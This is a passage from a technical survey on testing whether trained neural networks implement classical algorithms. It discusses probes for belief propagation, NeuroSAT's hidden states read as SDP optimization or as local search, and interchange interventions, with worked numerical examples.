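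To see what the layers contain, Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed the network trained to fill in symbols. For each layer and each level of the tree, they trained a separate probe with 64 hidden units on about 16,000 labeled sequences. Each probe used the vector at one position to predict that position's ancestor at the chosen level. The probes did well for ancestors up to the level of the layer probed, and worse for higher ones. Predicting an ancestor accurately requires information from the whole block under it, so the vector at a single position must already contain that information.

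Probes of this size could do some of the work themselves, but three checks make that an unlikely explanation:

- All the probes had the same size and the same amount of training data, so the probe alone can't account for the differences between layers.
- Probes trained only on the first and last positions lost some accuracy at the other positions, but ancestors still became readable in the same order.
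- Networks trained on filtered data let the probe recover ancestors only up to the level where the filter began. With $k = 2$, for example, these were the two levels just above the sequence.

The last check is the most convincing, because the architecture and the probe stay the same and only the network's training changes.

However, the probes recovered ancestors, not the messages that BP passes. When all the symbols under an ancestor are visible, the two are equivalent because the upward message puts all its probability on the true ancestor. A table that maps each pair of symbols to its parent gives the same result without any probabilities, and differs from BP only when some symbols are missing.

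A smaller grammar shows what a message probe could look for. Let there be two symbols, A and B. Parent A produces AA with probability 0.9 and BB with probability 0.1, while parent B produces AB or BA with equal probability. Suppose the left symbol of a pair is A, the right one is hidden, and the rest of the tree gives the parent an 80% chance of being B. The visible symbol has probability 0.9 of starting the pair AA if the parent is A, and 0.5 of starting AB if it is B. The upward message therefore gives A a probability of $0.9/1.4$, or 64%. Combining this with the rest of the tree gives

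$$\Pr(\text{parent is A}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.8} \approx 0.31$$

A is more likely under the message, but B is more likely under the belief. A probe trained to predict the ancestor learns to output the belief's 31%, if the hidden states contain that information. Also finding the message's 64% at the layer that handles this level would be much better evidence for BP.

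The construction that fits BP into four layers suggests something else to probe for. Textbook BP would first bring the downward message, 20% A and 80% B, to the parent and then use it to predict the hidden symbol. The construction has to start before any message arrives from the top, so it stores a table of what the hidden symbol would be for each possible parent: A with weight 0.9 if the parent is A, and B with weight 0.5 if the parent is B. As it moves up the tree, it replaces the parent in this table with higher and higher ancestors, and at the top it adds up the possibilities. Both methods give the hidden symbol a 31% chance of being A. With four symbols the table has 16 entries, and the construction needs 28 numbers per position, well within the network's 128. Probing for the table and for downward messages could tell the two methods apart.

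Garnier-Brun and colleagues concede that the construction isn't an exact explanation of the trained network, because it uses very sharp attention and separate coordinates for position and content, and they imposed neither in training. The task also doesn't require one layer per level. Networks with fewer than four layers could reach the best possible accuracy in predicting the root, and three layers needed only slightly more data than four. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) equates one layer with one round of BP, but these shallower networks have too few layers for that.

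The evidence supports the claim that the network gathers information up the tree and ends with nearly exact probabilities. Most output comparisons could not establish this much. BP is a natural candidate for how the network does this, but whether it computes BP's messages remains untested.

### Networks with BP built into their design

Some networks have an explicit place for every message. *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), for example, starts from BP's usual message rules. The designer of such a network has labeled the messages, but training can change what the numbers in those places mean, so the labels need testing too.

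Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, designed one version in which the meaning provably survives, at least at the end of a run. Let $\tilde n$ be the messages that BP would compute next from the current messages $n$. The network adds a learned correction $H$:

$$n_{\text{new}} = \tilde n + H(n - \tilde n)$$

If $H$ multiplies its input by a constant between zero and one, this is damping, a standard way to steady BP. A learned $H$ can be much richer and can adjust all the messages jointly. When the messages stop changing, $n_{\text{new}} = n$, so the remaining difference $\delta = n - \tilde n$ satisfies $\delta = H(\delta)$. For any trained weights that give $H$ zero as its only fixed point, $\delta = 0$ and the messages are exactly a fixed point of BP. Before they converge, the messages can be quite different from BP's.

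Kuck and colleagues trained this version on 50 grids of 100 variables to estimate the normalizing constant $Z$, which for a Boolean formula is the number of satisfying assignments. The trained network converged on all 50 new grids, while BP failed to converge on six within 200 iterations. On the other 44, the network's typical error in $\ln Z$ was 0.97, compared with 7.20 for BP. BP can have several fixed points, and the network often reached a better one. A comparison of outputs would therefore have been evidence against the network implementing BP, even though its final messages satisfy BP's equations exactly.

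The guarantee doesn't cover the freer versions, which apply learned functions to the messages or compute $Z$ from the beliefs at every layer. Kuck and colleagues used both changes for community detection on small graphs. BP leaves out of each message what the receiver had sent, and their experiment shows that this rule is useful. In one variant, the typical validation error rose from 5.63 to 8.43 without the rule, slightly worse than an ordinary GNN's 7.93. However, the rule can help a network whose messages don't have BP's values.

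These freer networks can start training as exact copies of BP if their learned functions initially return their inputs unchanged. Researchers can then measure how far the messages move at each layer by comparing messages for the same graphs before and after training. Even if the messages change a lot, a simple function might still convert them back to BP's values, so a probe would still be useful.

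NSNet, the SAT network introduced earlier, has no guarantee like the one for fixed points. In every round, it passes its message vectors, of 64 numbers each, through three learned networks. *NSNet* argues that these vectors have the same probabilistic meaning as BP's messages because BP is a special case of the architecture, but this is only a generic reading.

The trained network's behavior suggests that the meaning has changed. The table shows the share of formulas solved by rounding after different numbers of rounds, averaged over formulas of the training size and larger ones.

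| Method | 10 rounds | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 26.2% | 32.9% | 34.3% | 31.0% | 21.3% |
| NSNet, trained on exact probabilities | 35.4% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| NSNet, trained on single solutions | 26.6% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 21.8% |

BP deteriorates after 100 rounds, probably because its beliefs oscillate. NSNet trained on exact probabilities keeps improving, while the same architecture trained on single solutions performs best after ten rounds. The three procedures pass messages in the same pattern but can't all be computing the same messages.

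A version of NSNet trained to count solutions gives stronger evidence. It puts its learned beliefs into the formula that BP uses to estimate $\ln Z$. If those beliefs were BP's, the result would be BP's estimate. On a benchmark drawn largely from practical problems, NSNet's typical error was 0.94 and BP's was 20.42 at best, so the learned beliefs must differ from BP's. *NSNet* says of this result that the network can find "a better message passing algorithm rather than approximating BP". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network's states keep BP's meaning, unless that meaning is very loose.

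BP's message from a variable to a clause estimates how probable each value of the variable is when that clause is ignored. NSNet's vectors might correspond to these messages in a looser sense, by holding a better estimate of the same probability. On small formulas, one can compute the exact probability by removing the clause, listing all assignments that satisfy the rest, and finding the share in which the variable is true. One could then test how well a probe on the corresponding vector predicts this exact share and how well it predicts BP's estimate. The exact share seems the likelier match for the version trained on exact probabilities, since its training rewarded accurate probabilities whether or not BP would have produced them.

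## Two readings of NeuroSAT's hidden states: SDP vectors or local search

Hůla and colleagues compare NeuroSAT's literal vectors to those of a semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation as it is optimized, while *Concept Learning in the Wild* describes NeuroSAT as a local search like WalkSAT. Both accounts use measurements of hidden states, which are better evidence than matching scores. But a measurement favors one account only if the other algorithm would have produced a different result.

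### Comparing vectors that can be rotated

For formulas with two literals per clause, the relaxation gives each variable a unit vector $y_i$ and adds one more vector, $y_0$, for "true". A negated variable uses $-y_i$. The clause $x_i \lor x_j$ then contributes

$$\tfrac14\big(3 + y_0\cdot y_i + y_0\cdot y_j - y_i\cdot y_j\big)$$

If every vector equals $y_0$ or $-y_0$, this is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't.

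The objective depends only on the vectors' inner products, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change its value, and a solver's final coordinates depend on its random start. The comparison therefore has to use the matrix of inner products $Y$, where $Y_{ij} = y_i\cdot y_j$, which determines the vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

Hůla and colleagues calculated this matrix for their 16-number version of NeuroSAT on several hundred random two-literal formulas. After each round, they took the vectors of the positive literals, subtracted the mean, scaled each vector to unit length and evaluated the SDP objective. NeuroSAT has no vector for "true", so they estimated one by averaging the vectors of literals that were true in the extracted solution.

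The objective rose over the rounds but ended below the value that an SDP solver found. To test whether a poor estimate of $y_0$ caused this gap, they optimized the matrix from round 40 further with a gradient-based solver, which closed the gap on most formulas. For one formula, they show that the entries that changed most were the inner products with $y_0$. On some formulas the result was better than the reference solver's, so the reference solver had not always found the optimum.

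One can choose $y_0$ without using the solution. With the other vectors fixed, the objective is linear in $y_0$, so the best choice is the sum of the vectors of all literal occurrences, scaled to unit length. This would remove a possible bias, since a direction estimated from the final solution can make late rounds look better than early ones.

### Every assignment is a feasible SDP solution

The rising objective is weak evidence for the SDP reading because any assignment is a feasible solution of the relaxation. Setting each $y_i$ to $y_0$ or $-y_0$ meets all the constraints, and the objective then equals the number of satisfied clauses. Any solver that satisfies more clauses as it runs therefore raises the SDP objective, whatever algorithm it uses.

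Suppose WalkSAT runs on a satisfiable formula with 100 two-literal clauses. Its random first assignment satisfies about 75 of them, and its last one satisfies all 100, so the SDP objective climbs from about 75 to 100. An SDP solver that starts from random vectors in many dimensions also begins near 75, because the vectors' inner products are close to zero.

WalkSAT would also score below the SDP solver. For the single clause $x_i \lor x_j$, the optimal vectors lie 60 degrees on either side of $y_0$, so their inner products with $y_0$ are both 0.5 and their inner product with each other is −0.5. The clause then contributes 1.125 to the SDP objective. Under an assignment it can contribute at most 1, so even an assignment that satisfies every clause can score below the relaxed optimum.

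For the same reason, a relaxed value equal to the number of clauses doesn't prove that a formula is satisfiable, although Hůla and colleagues describe it as a test. The four possible clauses on two variables contribute exactly 3 for any choice of vectors. Adding eight clauses, each on its own new variables, brings the relaxed optimum to $3 + 8\times 1.125 = 12$. This equals the number of clauses, but no assignment satisfies more than 11 of them.

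Centering and scaling the vectors makes the two readings even harder to tell apart. Suppose the positive literals form two tight clusters at $a$ and $b$, with a share $p$ of them at $a$. Subtracting the mean moves the first cluster to $(1-p)(a-b)$ and the second to $-p(a-b)$. Scaling then makes the two clusters opposite, wherever they were originally. So once NeuroSAT's vectors have formed two clusters and $y_0$ points toward the "true" one, the calculated objective is close to the number of clauses that the cluster assignment satisfies.

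It is also unsurprising that further optimization closed the gap. Yau and colleagues point out that, with enough dimensions, the local optima of the vector problem are nearly as good as the global one. A gradient solver should therefore reach the optimum from almost any start, including an assignment found by WalkSAT, if a small random change first moves the vectors off their common line. The entries that change most may not be informative either. If the single clause starts with $x_i$ true and $x_j$ false, the inner products with $y_0$ change by 0.5 and 1.5, while the one between the variables changes by only 0.5. This start is an ordinary assignment, yet it produces the pattern that Hůla and colleagues found.

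### Formulas on which SDP vectors stay spread out

The relaxation's prediction is more distinctive on formulas with an integrality gap. The five-vertex ring from the Max-Cut examples becomes such a formula if we replace each edge between $i$ and $j$ with the clauses $x_i \lor x_j$ and $\neg x_i \lor \neg x_j$. Both clauses hold if the variables differ, and only one holds if they are equal. The best assignment satisfies nine of the ten clauses, while the relaxed optimum is about 9.52.

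| | Optimal SDP vectors | Best assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Inner products along the five edges | all −0.81 | four are −1, one is +1 |
| Objective | 9.52 | 9 |
| Arrangement of vectors | five directions in a plane | two opposite clusters |

If a network's vectors scored above 9 on this formula, no single assignment could explain the score. Uncertainty about the assignment couldn't explain it either, because if the inner products were averages over many assignments, the objective would be the average number of satisfied clauses, which is also at most 9.

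This test won't work for the original NeuroSAT on the ring itself, because all the literals start from the same vector and have equivalent neighborhoods, so they stay identical in every round. Random starting vectors, which Hůla and colleagues used for their restarts, would make the literals differ. Irregular two-literal formulas with a gap would also work. In either case, the experimenter should compare the network's score with both the best assignment's score and the SDP solver's.

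### Training on a related loss

Hůla and colleagues also trained the network directly on a loss that they describe as SDP-like:

$$\sum_{c}\ \prod_{l\in c}\frac{1 - s_l\,(y_l\cdot y_0)}{2}$$

Here $s_l$ is $-1$ if the variable is negated in the clause and $+1$ otherwise. The network trained on this loss classified about 73% of formulas correctly, compared with 85% for the network trained on satisfiability. Optimizing the vectors directly on the same loss, without a network, gave about 65% accuracy.

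These two methods call a formula satisfiable only when they find a satisfying assignment, so they are always right on unsatisfiable formulas. If half the formulas were unsatisfiable, as in NeuroSAT's paired data, the methods solved only about 46% and 30% of the satisfiable ones. The network trained on satisfiability solved 80% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas from one start. NeuroSAT therefore does considerably better than plain descent on this loss.

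But the loss contains no inner products between variables, so it is not really an SDP objective. It is the expected number of unsatisfied clauses when each variable is independently true with probability $(1 + y_l\cdot y_0)/2$, so one number per variable is enough to compute it. It also has no integrality gap, since any single probability can move to 0 or 1 without increasing the loss. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against descent on these probabilities than against an SDP.

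The experiment produced a different set of weights, so it doesn't show what the network trained on satisfiability does. Hůla and colleagues did find that the architecture can learn from this loss without the gradual increase in formula size that they used for ordinary training.

### Restarts and decimation

Both analogies led to improvements. Hůla and colleagues restarted the network from random initial states, much as one might run an SDP solver from different starting points, and this solved more formulas. They also borrowed decimation from belief propagation (BP). They took many solved formulas and computed one average vector for all the literals that came out true and another for all those that came out false. After a failed run, they fixed every variable whose vector lay within a chosen distance of either average, simplified the formula and ran the network again.

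The table compares two ways of using at most 32 runs per formula.

| Satisfiable formulas | 32 starts | 16 starts, then decimation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 89.1% | 94% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 96% | 100% |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Logical circuits | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 47% | 51.5% |

The success of a borrowed technique is evidence for a mechanism only if the technique would have failed under the alternatives. Restarts also help local search. In Yau and colleagues' tests on random formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, WalkSAT left an average of 0.94 clauses unsatisfied with one start and 0.14 with 100 starts. If an SDP has a single optimum and its solver always converges, restarting would not help, because each run would return a rotated copy of the same vectors.

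Decimation requires only a measure of confidence that predicts which values are right. Running WalkSAT many times and counting how often each variable ends up true would give such a measure. The result does show that NeuroSAT's vectors contain a useful measure of confidence. The Latin squares had unique solutions, so fixing a single variable incorrectly would have made the formula unsatisfiable. Decimation solved all 14 of the 9×9 squares that remained after the first 16 starts, so for each of them at least one run had identified a set of variables whose values were all correct.

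Hůla and colleagues also removed the voting layer and classified formulas only by how well the literal vectors separated into two clusters. Accuracy stayed at 85%. Neither reading yet explains why the clusters fail to form on unsatisfiable formulas, which in NeuroSAT's data are only one literal away from being satisfiable. On such a formula, local search would still have a complete assignment, with perhaps one violated clause, and the SDP objective would differ from the satisfiable version's in only one term.

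### What a non-convex objective would mean

A network that ran an SDP solver on its vectors would be optimizing a non-convex function, because an SDP is convex as a function of the inner-product matrix $Y$ but not as a function of the vectors. With one-dimensional vectors, each $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the problem is MaxSAT itself. With enough dimensions, the problem is still non-convex but has almost no bad local optima. This makes the contrast drawn by Mojžíšek and colleagues less clear. They concluded from stuck runs and varying solutions that their newer network, unlike an SDP, optimizes a non-convex objective.

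Mojžíšek and colleagues also propose reading the network's updates as gradient descent on a sphere, because each update ends by scaling the vectors to unit length. The final layer would then do the rounding. They leave the derivation to future work, and nobody can check whether the updates follow the objective's gradient until someone writes the objective down.

### An assignment and its support

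*Concept Learning in the Wild* examines 500-round runs of the original network on 8,300 satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause. The formulas were sparse random, dense random or planted.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They averaged over all formulas and rounds for each type of formula. The first direction accounted for about 90% of the variance and the second for about 8%. Keeping only the 16 largest of the 128 entries in each direction gave almost the same results in the later analyses.

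A literal's sign along the first direction gives its truth value. The assignment is consistent only if every literal and its negation have opposite signs. They had the same sign for only 3.2% of variables in dense random formulas and 2.0% in planted ones.

The 90% figure is also relevant to the SDP reading. On the five-vertex ring, each of two directions accounts for half of the variance in the optimal SDP vectors. Vectors that vary mostly along one line look more like an assignment with a different strength for each variable. However, the average covers 500 rounds, most of them after the vectors have settled, so it could hide an early period when the vectors use more directions.

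The strength along the first direction tracks a variable's support, which is the number of clauses in which its literal is the only true one. Support equals WalkSAT's breakcount, since flipping the variable breaks exactly those clauses.

The table shows where literals with each level of support fall along the first direction in dense random formulas, ignoring sign. Each percentage is the share of those literals within the stated range. Near misses ended with about 1% of variables differing from a satisfying assignment, and distant failures with more than 10%.

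| Support | Range | Successful runs | Near misses | Distant failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6–2.8 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.4–3.0 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 2.6–3.2 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

In successful runs, 81% of literals with zero support lay between 0 and 1.5, well separated from most other literals. The ranges for literals with support of two and three overlap heavily, so the network separates low support from high support better than it separates the higher values from each other.

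The clause vectors contain related information. Among clauses with exactly one true literal, 89% had positive values along the clause vectors' first direction in dense random formulas, 97% in planted formulas, and 61% in sparse formulas, where support is less common.

A WalkSAT reading requires these internal quantities, which are much more specific than a correct final answer. The weaker match in failed runs suggests that the encoding matters for success, but it could also be a result of the failure. If a network is still changing many values, its vectors may lag behind the current assignment and match that assignment's support less well.

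The most simplified network in the paper suggests how message passing could compute support. It keeps no separate memory for clauses:

$$C \leftarrow \tanh\big(W_1 M^{\top}L\big),\qquad L \leftarrow \tanh\big(W_2\,MC + W_3(L - \text{Flip}(L))\big)$$

This leaves out constant terms and writes the learned matrices loosely as $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. If true literals are near $+1$ along some direction and false ones near $-1$, the sum a three-literal clause receives is about $-1$ with one true literal, $+1$ with two and $+3$ with three. The clause can therefore signal that it has only one true literal, and a true literal can add up these signals to get its support. Because this network learned from NeuroSAT's vectors, finding support in it too isn't independent evidence. But it has 91% fewer weights, which should make its update rule easier to work out.

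### Support in SDP gradients

Support is less specific to local search than it first appears. For the two-literal clause $x_i \lor x_j$, the gradient of the SDP objective with respect to $y_i$ is

$$\tfrac14\,(y_0 - y_j)$$

If $x_j$ is true and $y_j = y_0$, this is zero. If $x_j$ is false and $y_j = -y_0$, it is $\frac12 y_0$, which pulls $x_i$ toward "true". A clause therefore pulls on a variable only when the clause's other literal is false. At a satisfying assignment, these are exactly the clauses that the variable supports, so the total pull on its vector is half its support. Similarly, in BP a clause pushes hardest on a variable when the clause's other literals are probably false.

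A network that computed SDP gradients could thus also have support in its hidden states. NeuroSAT's vectors don't have to be unit vectors, so a stronger pull could move a vector farther from the center. This distance might also provide the confidence that made decimation work for Hůla and colleagues, but nobody has tested this.

The network's starting assignment is even less specific. After one round, NeuroSAT's assignment was exactly the majority vote, in which each variable takes the value that makes more of its literals true. The architecture almost forces this. All literals start with the same vector and every clause has three literals, so in the first round all clauses get the same vector too. Each literal then receives the same message from every clause that contains it. At this point literals can differ only in how often they occur, and training only has to make the more frequent ones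 look "more true".

BP and SDP gradient ascent also tend to move toward the majority vote in their first step, because each clause initially pushes its literals by a similar amount. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment, so if anything this finding fits it less well.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* also finds that the first two directions together encode how many times a variable occurs in the formula. A probe can usually read such counts from even an untrained graph network (see the discussion of probes). An untrained copy of NeuroSAT would be a useful control for both occurrence counts and support.

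### Adding a clause that breaks the formula

The researchers read the vectors and also changed the input. They took planted formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, and in each chose three variables from the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. They then added one clause that required at least one of the three to take the opposite value, which made the formula unsatisfiable.

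In the network's final state, the three variables moved into the zone where variables with zero support normally lie, as did literals from clauses that the three had supported. When the researchers chose three variables outside the backbone, the formula stayed satisfiable and there was no visible change. They inspected 100 plots, for densities between 9 and 16, and report that the pattern was consistent.

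This experiment shows that the network responds to a single contradictory clause among 15,001, mainly at the variables involved. It also makes it harder to read the first direction simply as support. At 15 clauses per variable, a variable occurs in about 45 clauses and supplies the only true literal in about one seventh of them. Each of the three variables has a support of around six under the planted assignment, yet the network groups them with variables that have none. The vectors seem to encode something closer to confidence, which usually follows support but can fall sharply when a contradiction appears.

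A second test used formulas with 100 variables and known backbones from a public benchmark library. All the backbone variables lay outside the zero-support zone whenever NeuroSAT solved a formula, and at least one lay inside whenever it failed. The result for solved formulas mostly follows from a good encoding of support, because a backbone variable can't have zero support in a satisfying assignment. If it did, flipping it would give another satisfying assignment, so it wouldn't be in the backbone.

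### NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm

From these findings, *Concept Learning in the Wild* writes NeuroSAT as a short algorithm:

1. Start with the majority vote.
2. Compute the support of every variable during the first 30 rounds.
3. In each later round, pick a variable at random, with higher probability for lower support, and flip it.

The last step uses measured flip rates. After round 30, the network changed fewer than two variables per round on average, and variables with low support changed most often. Both patterns resemble WalkSAT, which flips one variable per step and favors variables with low breakcounts.

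But we would expect few late changes from any method that is converging. WalkSAT has a more specific feature, which is that it flips only variables in unsatisfied clauses. The textbook version doesn't include this condition, and the flip rates are broken down only by support. The difference would be easy to measure. If a formula has 1,500 variables and ten unsatisfied clauses, at most 30 variables, or 2%, occur in those clauses. WalkSAT would flip only these, while a method that flipped low-support variables anywhere in the formula would usually flip others.

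The textbook version also leaves out much of the search. During the first 30 rounds, NeuroSAT flips tens of variables per round and moves closer to a satisfying assignment. *Concept Learning in the Wild* makes no claim about what guides these flips. Selsam and colleagues trained the original network for only 26 rounds, so the local-search rule describes its behavior only in rounds beyond those used in training.

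The missing part may greatly affect speed. The researchers changed WalkSAT so that its use of support was closer to NeuroSAT's. With probability 2/3, the new version flips a zero-support variable from an unsatisfied clause, and with probability 1/3 it flips a variable with support one. It converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT on formulas with 1,500 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable. NeuroSAT was faster still, even though all the methods started from the majority vote.

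The paper says that its pseudo-code captures the guiding principles but is not "an exact mirror" of the network's execution, which is a fair description. Showing that NeuroSAT implements this algorithm would also require predicting which variable it flips next. The network is deterministic, so the random choice in the pseudo-code stands in for a rule that nobody has identified.

### Why the two readings have not met

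The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | SDP reading | Local-search reading |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 16 | 128 |
| Networks that transform messages | Removed | Kept |
| Formulas | Random, two literals per clause | Random and planted, three literals per clause |
| Rounds | 40 | 500, with the flipping rule from round 31 |
| Quantity measured | SDP objective | Assignment and support |
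| Classical comparison | SDP solver | WalkSAT and its variants |

Neither study tested one reading against the other. Hůla and colleagues did not plot the SDP objective for WalkSAT's assignments, and the local-search study did not look for inner products that differ from those of an assignment. Both readings could be right, but for different networks or different parts of a run. Hůla and colleagues also leave open how the messages and updates would carry out the optimization.

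The difference in clause length also matters, because relaxations for three-literal clauses can need more than one vector per variable. Yau and colleagues' relaxation adds a vector $y_{ij}$ for every pair of variables in a clause, and its constraints include $y_i\cdot y_j = y_{ij}\cdot y_0$. NeuroSAT has no nodes for pairs of variables, so extending the SDP reading to this relaxation would require finding the pair vectors elsewhere, perhaps within the clause vectors.

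### OptGNN as a network with a known objective

OptGNN would be a useful control for the SDP reading. Yau and colleagues designed it so that, with suitable weights, it runs SDP gradient steps, and they trained it by minimizing a penalized version of the relaxed objective. Its vectors should therefore score well on any test meant to detect SDP optimization.

But the answers alone wouldn't identify the process. On random formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, OptGNN left an average of 4.46 clauses unsatisfied, compared with 6.85 for gradient descent on the same penalized objective and 12.38 for a separate SDP solver. Yau and colleagues attribute OptGNN's advantage over SDP solvers to weights that adapt to the data. In practice, OptGNN also uses fewer dimensions than their theorem requires. A network trained on an SDP objective can give clearly better answers than an SDP solver, so NeuroSAT's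 better answers wouldn't rule out a similar process.

OptGNN's vectors can also produce an upper bound on the optimum. The method works for "any set of vectors", which makes it usable on other networks. For an unweighted Max-Cut problem with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, let $A$ be the adjacency matrix and let $\lambda_i$ be the length of the sum of the vectors of $i$'s neighbors. If $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ with the $\lambda_i$ added to its diagonal, no cut can contain more edges than

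$$\frac{m}{2} + \frac14\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i - n\mu\Big)$$

On the five-vertex ring, the optimal SDP vectors give $\lambda_i \approx 1.618$ for every vertex and $\mu = 0$, so the bound is 4.52, the same as the relaxed optimum. The vectors of a best cut give $\lambda = (0, 2, 2, 2, 0)$ and $\mu \approx -1.30$. The bound is then 5.63, which is useless because the ring has only five edges. These vectors lack the information needed for a good bound, even though the cut is optimal.

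A bound of this kind could therefore distinguish SDP vectors from an assignment much better than a rising objective. On random graphs with 100 vertices, OptGNN's bounds were about 20 above the SDP solver's, but took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.5. Similar bounds exist for two-literal formulas, and the experimenter could calculate them from NeuroSAT's vectors.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

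The experiment should run one trained NeuroSAT from random starting vectors on irregular two-literal formulas that have an integrality gap and are small enough for an exact solver to find the best assignment. After every round, the experimenter would record the SDP objective with the best choice of $y_0$, the bound from the vectors, the current assignment, and the variables that changed. Taking the same measurements on a gradient-based SDP solver, OptGNN and WalkSAT would show what each quantity looks like when the method is known.

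If NeuroSAT's objective rose above the value of the best assignment and its bound approached the relaxed optimum, local search on an assignment could not explain the vectors. If the objective never exceeded that value and nearly all the changed variables came from unsatisfied clauses, the local-search reading would be much more convincing. Results between these extremes might mean that the vectors represent uncertain beliefs about the variables, as in BP.

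The first 30 rounds need a separate analysis because the SDP measurements come mostly from this period, and the textbook local search algorithm doesn't explain the flips that occur in it. The network could therefore optimize spread-out vectors at first and then repair the resulting assignment a few variables at a time.

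## Testing a reading by changing the hidden states

A network can store a quantity that it never uses. *Parasite Features* gives an extreme example, in which a language model gains one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A probe can read the gender from this neuron perfectly, but the model behaves exactly as before. NeuroSAT's vectors could likewise contain something close to BP's messages, as a by-product of summing over neighbors, while the network computes its assignment another way. Probe controls can't detect that the information is unused, because it really is present.

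The swap between two runs described earlier, called an interchange intervention, tests whether the network uses the quantity. It copies a value from the source run into the base run. If the network uses the quantity as the candidate algorithm does, the base run's output should change as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) was an early application of this method.

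### Swapping a message on a chain

This example has three variables in a row, with couplings of $\tanh J = 0.5$ and evidence only on the first variable. The evidence is $\tanh h = 0.5$ in the base run and $\tanh h = -0.5$ in the source run. BP halves the hyperbolic tangent of the message at each edge. The last column below shows the base run after the experimenter replaces the message from the first variable to the middle one with its value from the source run and holds it fixed.

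| | Base run | Source run | Base run with swapped message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from first to middle (tanh) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Message from middle to last (tanh) | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| First variable, probability of +1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Middle variable | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Last variable | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In an ordinary run, no amount of evidence on the first variable produces the last column, so a network can't pass the test just by being accurate.

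The first variable stays at 0.75 because, in BP, the middle variable's message back to the first variable leaves out what the first variable sent. If the middle variable sent back its whole belief instead, the first variable would be at 0.794 in the base run and 0.700 after the swap.

If the network implements BP, the effect should last only one round. BP recomputes every message in every round, so if the experimenter swaps the message only once, the last variable should drop to 0.4375 in the next round and return to 0.5625 in the round after that. In a network that kept the change in a longer memory, the variable would return more slowly.

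In a GNN, information from the first variable can reach the last one only through the middle one. If the experimenter copies the middle variable's whole vector and holds it there, the last variable should therefore follow the source run in almost any accurate GNN, whatever algorithm it uses. One solution is to copy only the directions that a probe has linked to the message, and to make the source run differ in a second way, for example by giving the middle variable its own evidence, with a hyperbolic tangent of 0.5, only in that run. Copying just the message still gives 0.4375 for the last variable, while copying the middle variable's own evidence as well gives 0.571.

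The size of the change can also distinguish BP from other ways of combining evidence. If the middle variable has this evidence in both runs, BP combines it with the message by adding log-odds, and the swap moves the last variable's probability from 0.667 to 0.571. In a network that adds a separate correction to the probability for each piece of evidence, as the transformer studied by Piotrowski and colleagues did before its feed-forward layer, the swap would move it from 0.6875 to 0.5625.

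The clearest evidence against BP would be if the last variable's probability stayed at 0.5625 while the swapped message was held in place, even though the probe reads that message perfectly. The network would then not be using the message at that location, although it might have a second copy elsewhere. It would also count against BP if the first variable's probability changed, or if the last variable's probability changed by the wrong amount.

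A successful swap would still be consistent with some other algorithms. For example, variable elimination produces the same message on this chain when it sums out the first variable. Distinguishing it from BP requires a graph with a loop, where BP is no longer exact.

### Experiments on trained solvers

Experiments that swap BP messages or SDP vectors between runs of a trained solver seem to be very rare, if there are any. The experiment that added a contradictory clause to NeuroSAT's formulas changed the input, so it doesn't show which parts of the hidden state the network uses. Researchers have, however, intervened on networks that solve related problems.

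*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* comes closest to testing for BP. Its networks infer a hidden cause from some of that cause's effects. The researchers shifted the hidden states by different amounts along the direction that seemed to encode belief in the cause. If this direction works as a Bayesian belief, the probability of the cause and the prediction for an effect not yet seen should change together, in the proportion that Bayes's rule requires. Across 135 combinations of model and context, the measured responses were close to the predicted ones, including in contexts held out from training.

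A cause with several effects forms a small tree, so belief propagation (BP) would be a natural way to do this calculation. But the experiment changed a belief, and every exact method ends with the same beliefs, so the result can't distinguish BP from the others. A test of BP's messages would change one effect's contribution without changing the others.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) copied parts of hidden states in an eight-layer transformer that correctly completes 97.5% of test Sudoku grids. Probes for whether a digit is present in a particular row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers, while probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80%. The row, column or box therefore seemed to be a more useful unit than the cell.

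To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow paired each of 300 boards with the same board one step later, after a digit had been placed in a cell. They copied three components from the later board's hidden state into the earlier one's. These components mark the digit as present in the cell's row, column and box, so a solver that relies on them should no longer place the digit in that cell. The placement's score averaged 16.8 before the change, which lowered it by about 25 at the fourth layer. The network's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

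This is good evidence that the network uses these components, but weaker evidence of how it uses them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often push a network into states it doesn't normally reach, and a large enough disturbance could change the top choice by itself. But at layers three and four, the new top choice was a valid placement on the original board in 73–76% of cases, so the network usually still worked sensibly.

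A stricter test would be to predict the new choice. Suppose another empty cell in the same row can hold only a 4 or a 7, and the swap marks 4 as present in the row. That leaves only 7 for the cell, so a solver that fills cells with one remaining candidate should become more likely to put a 7 there.

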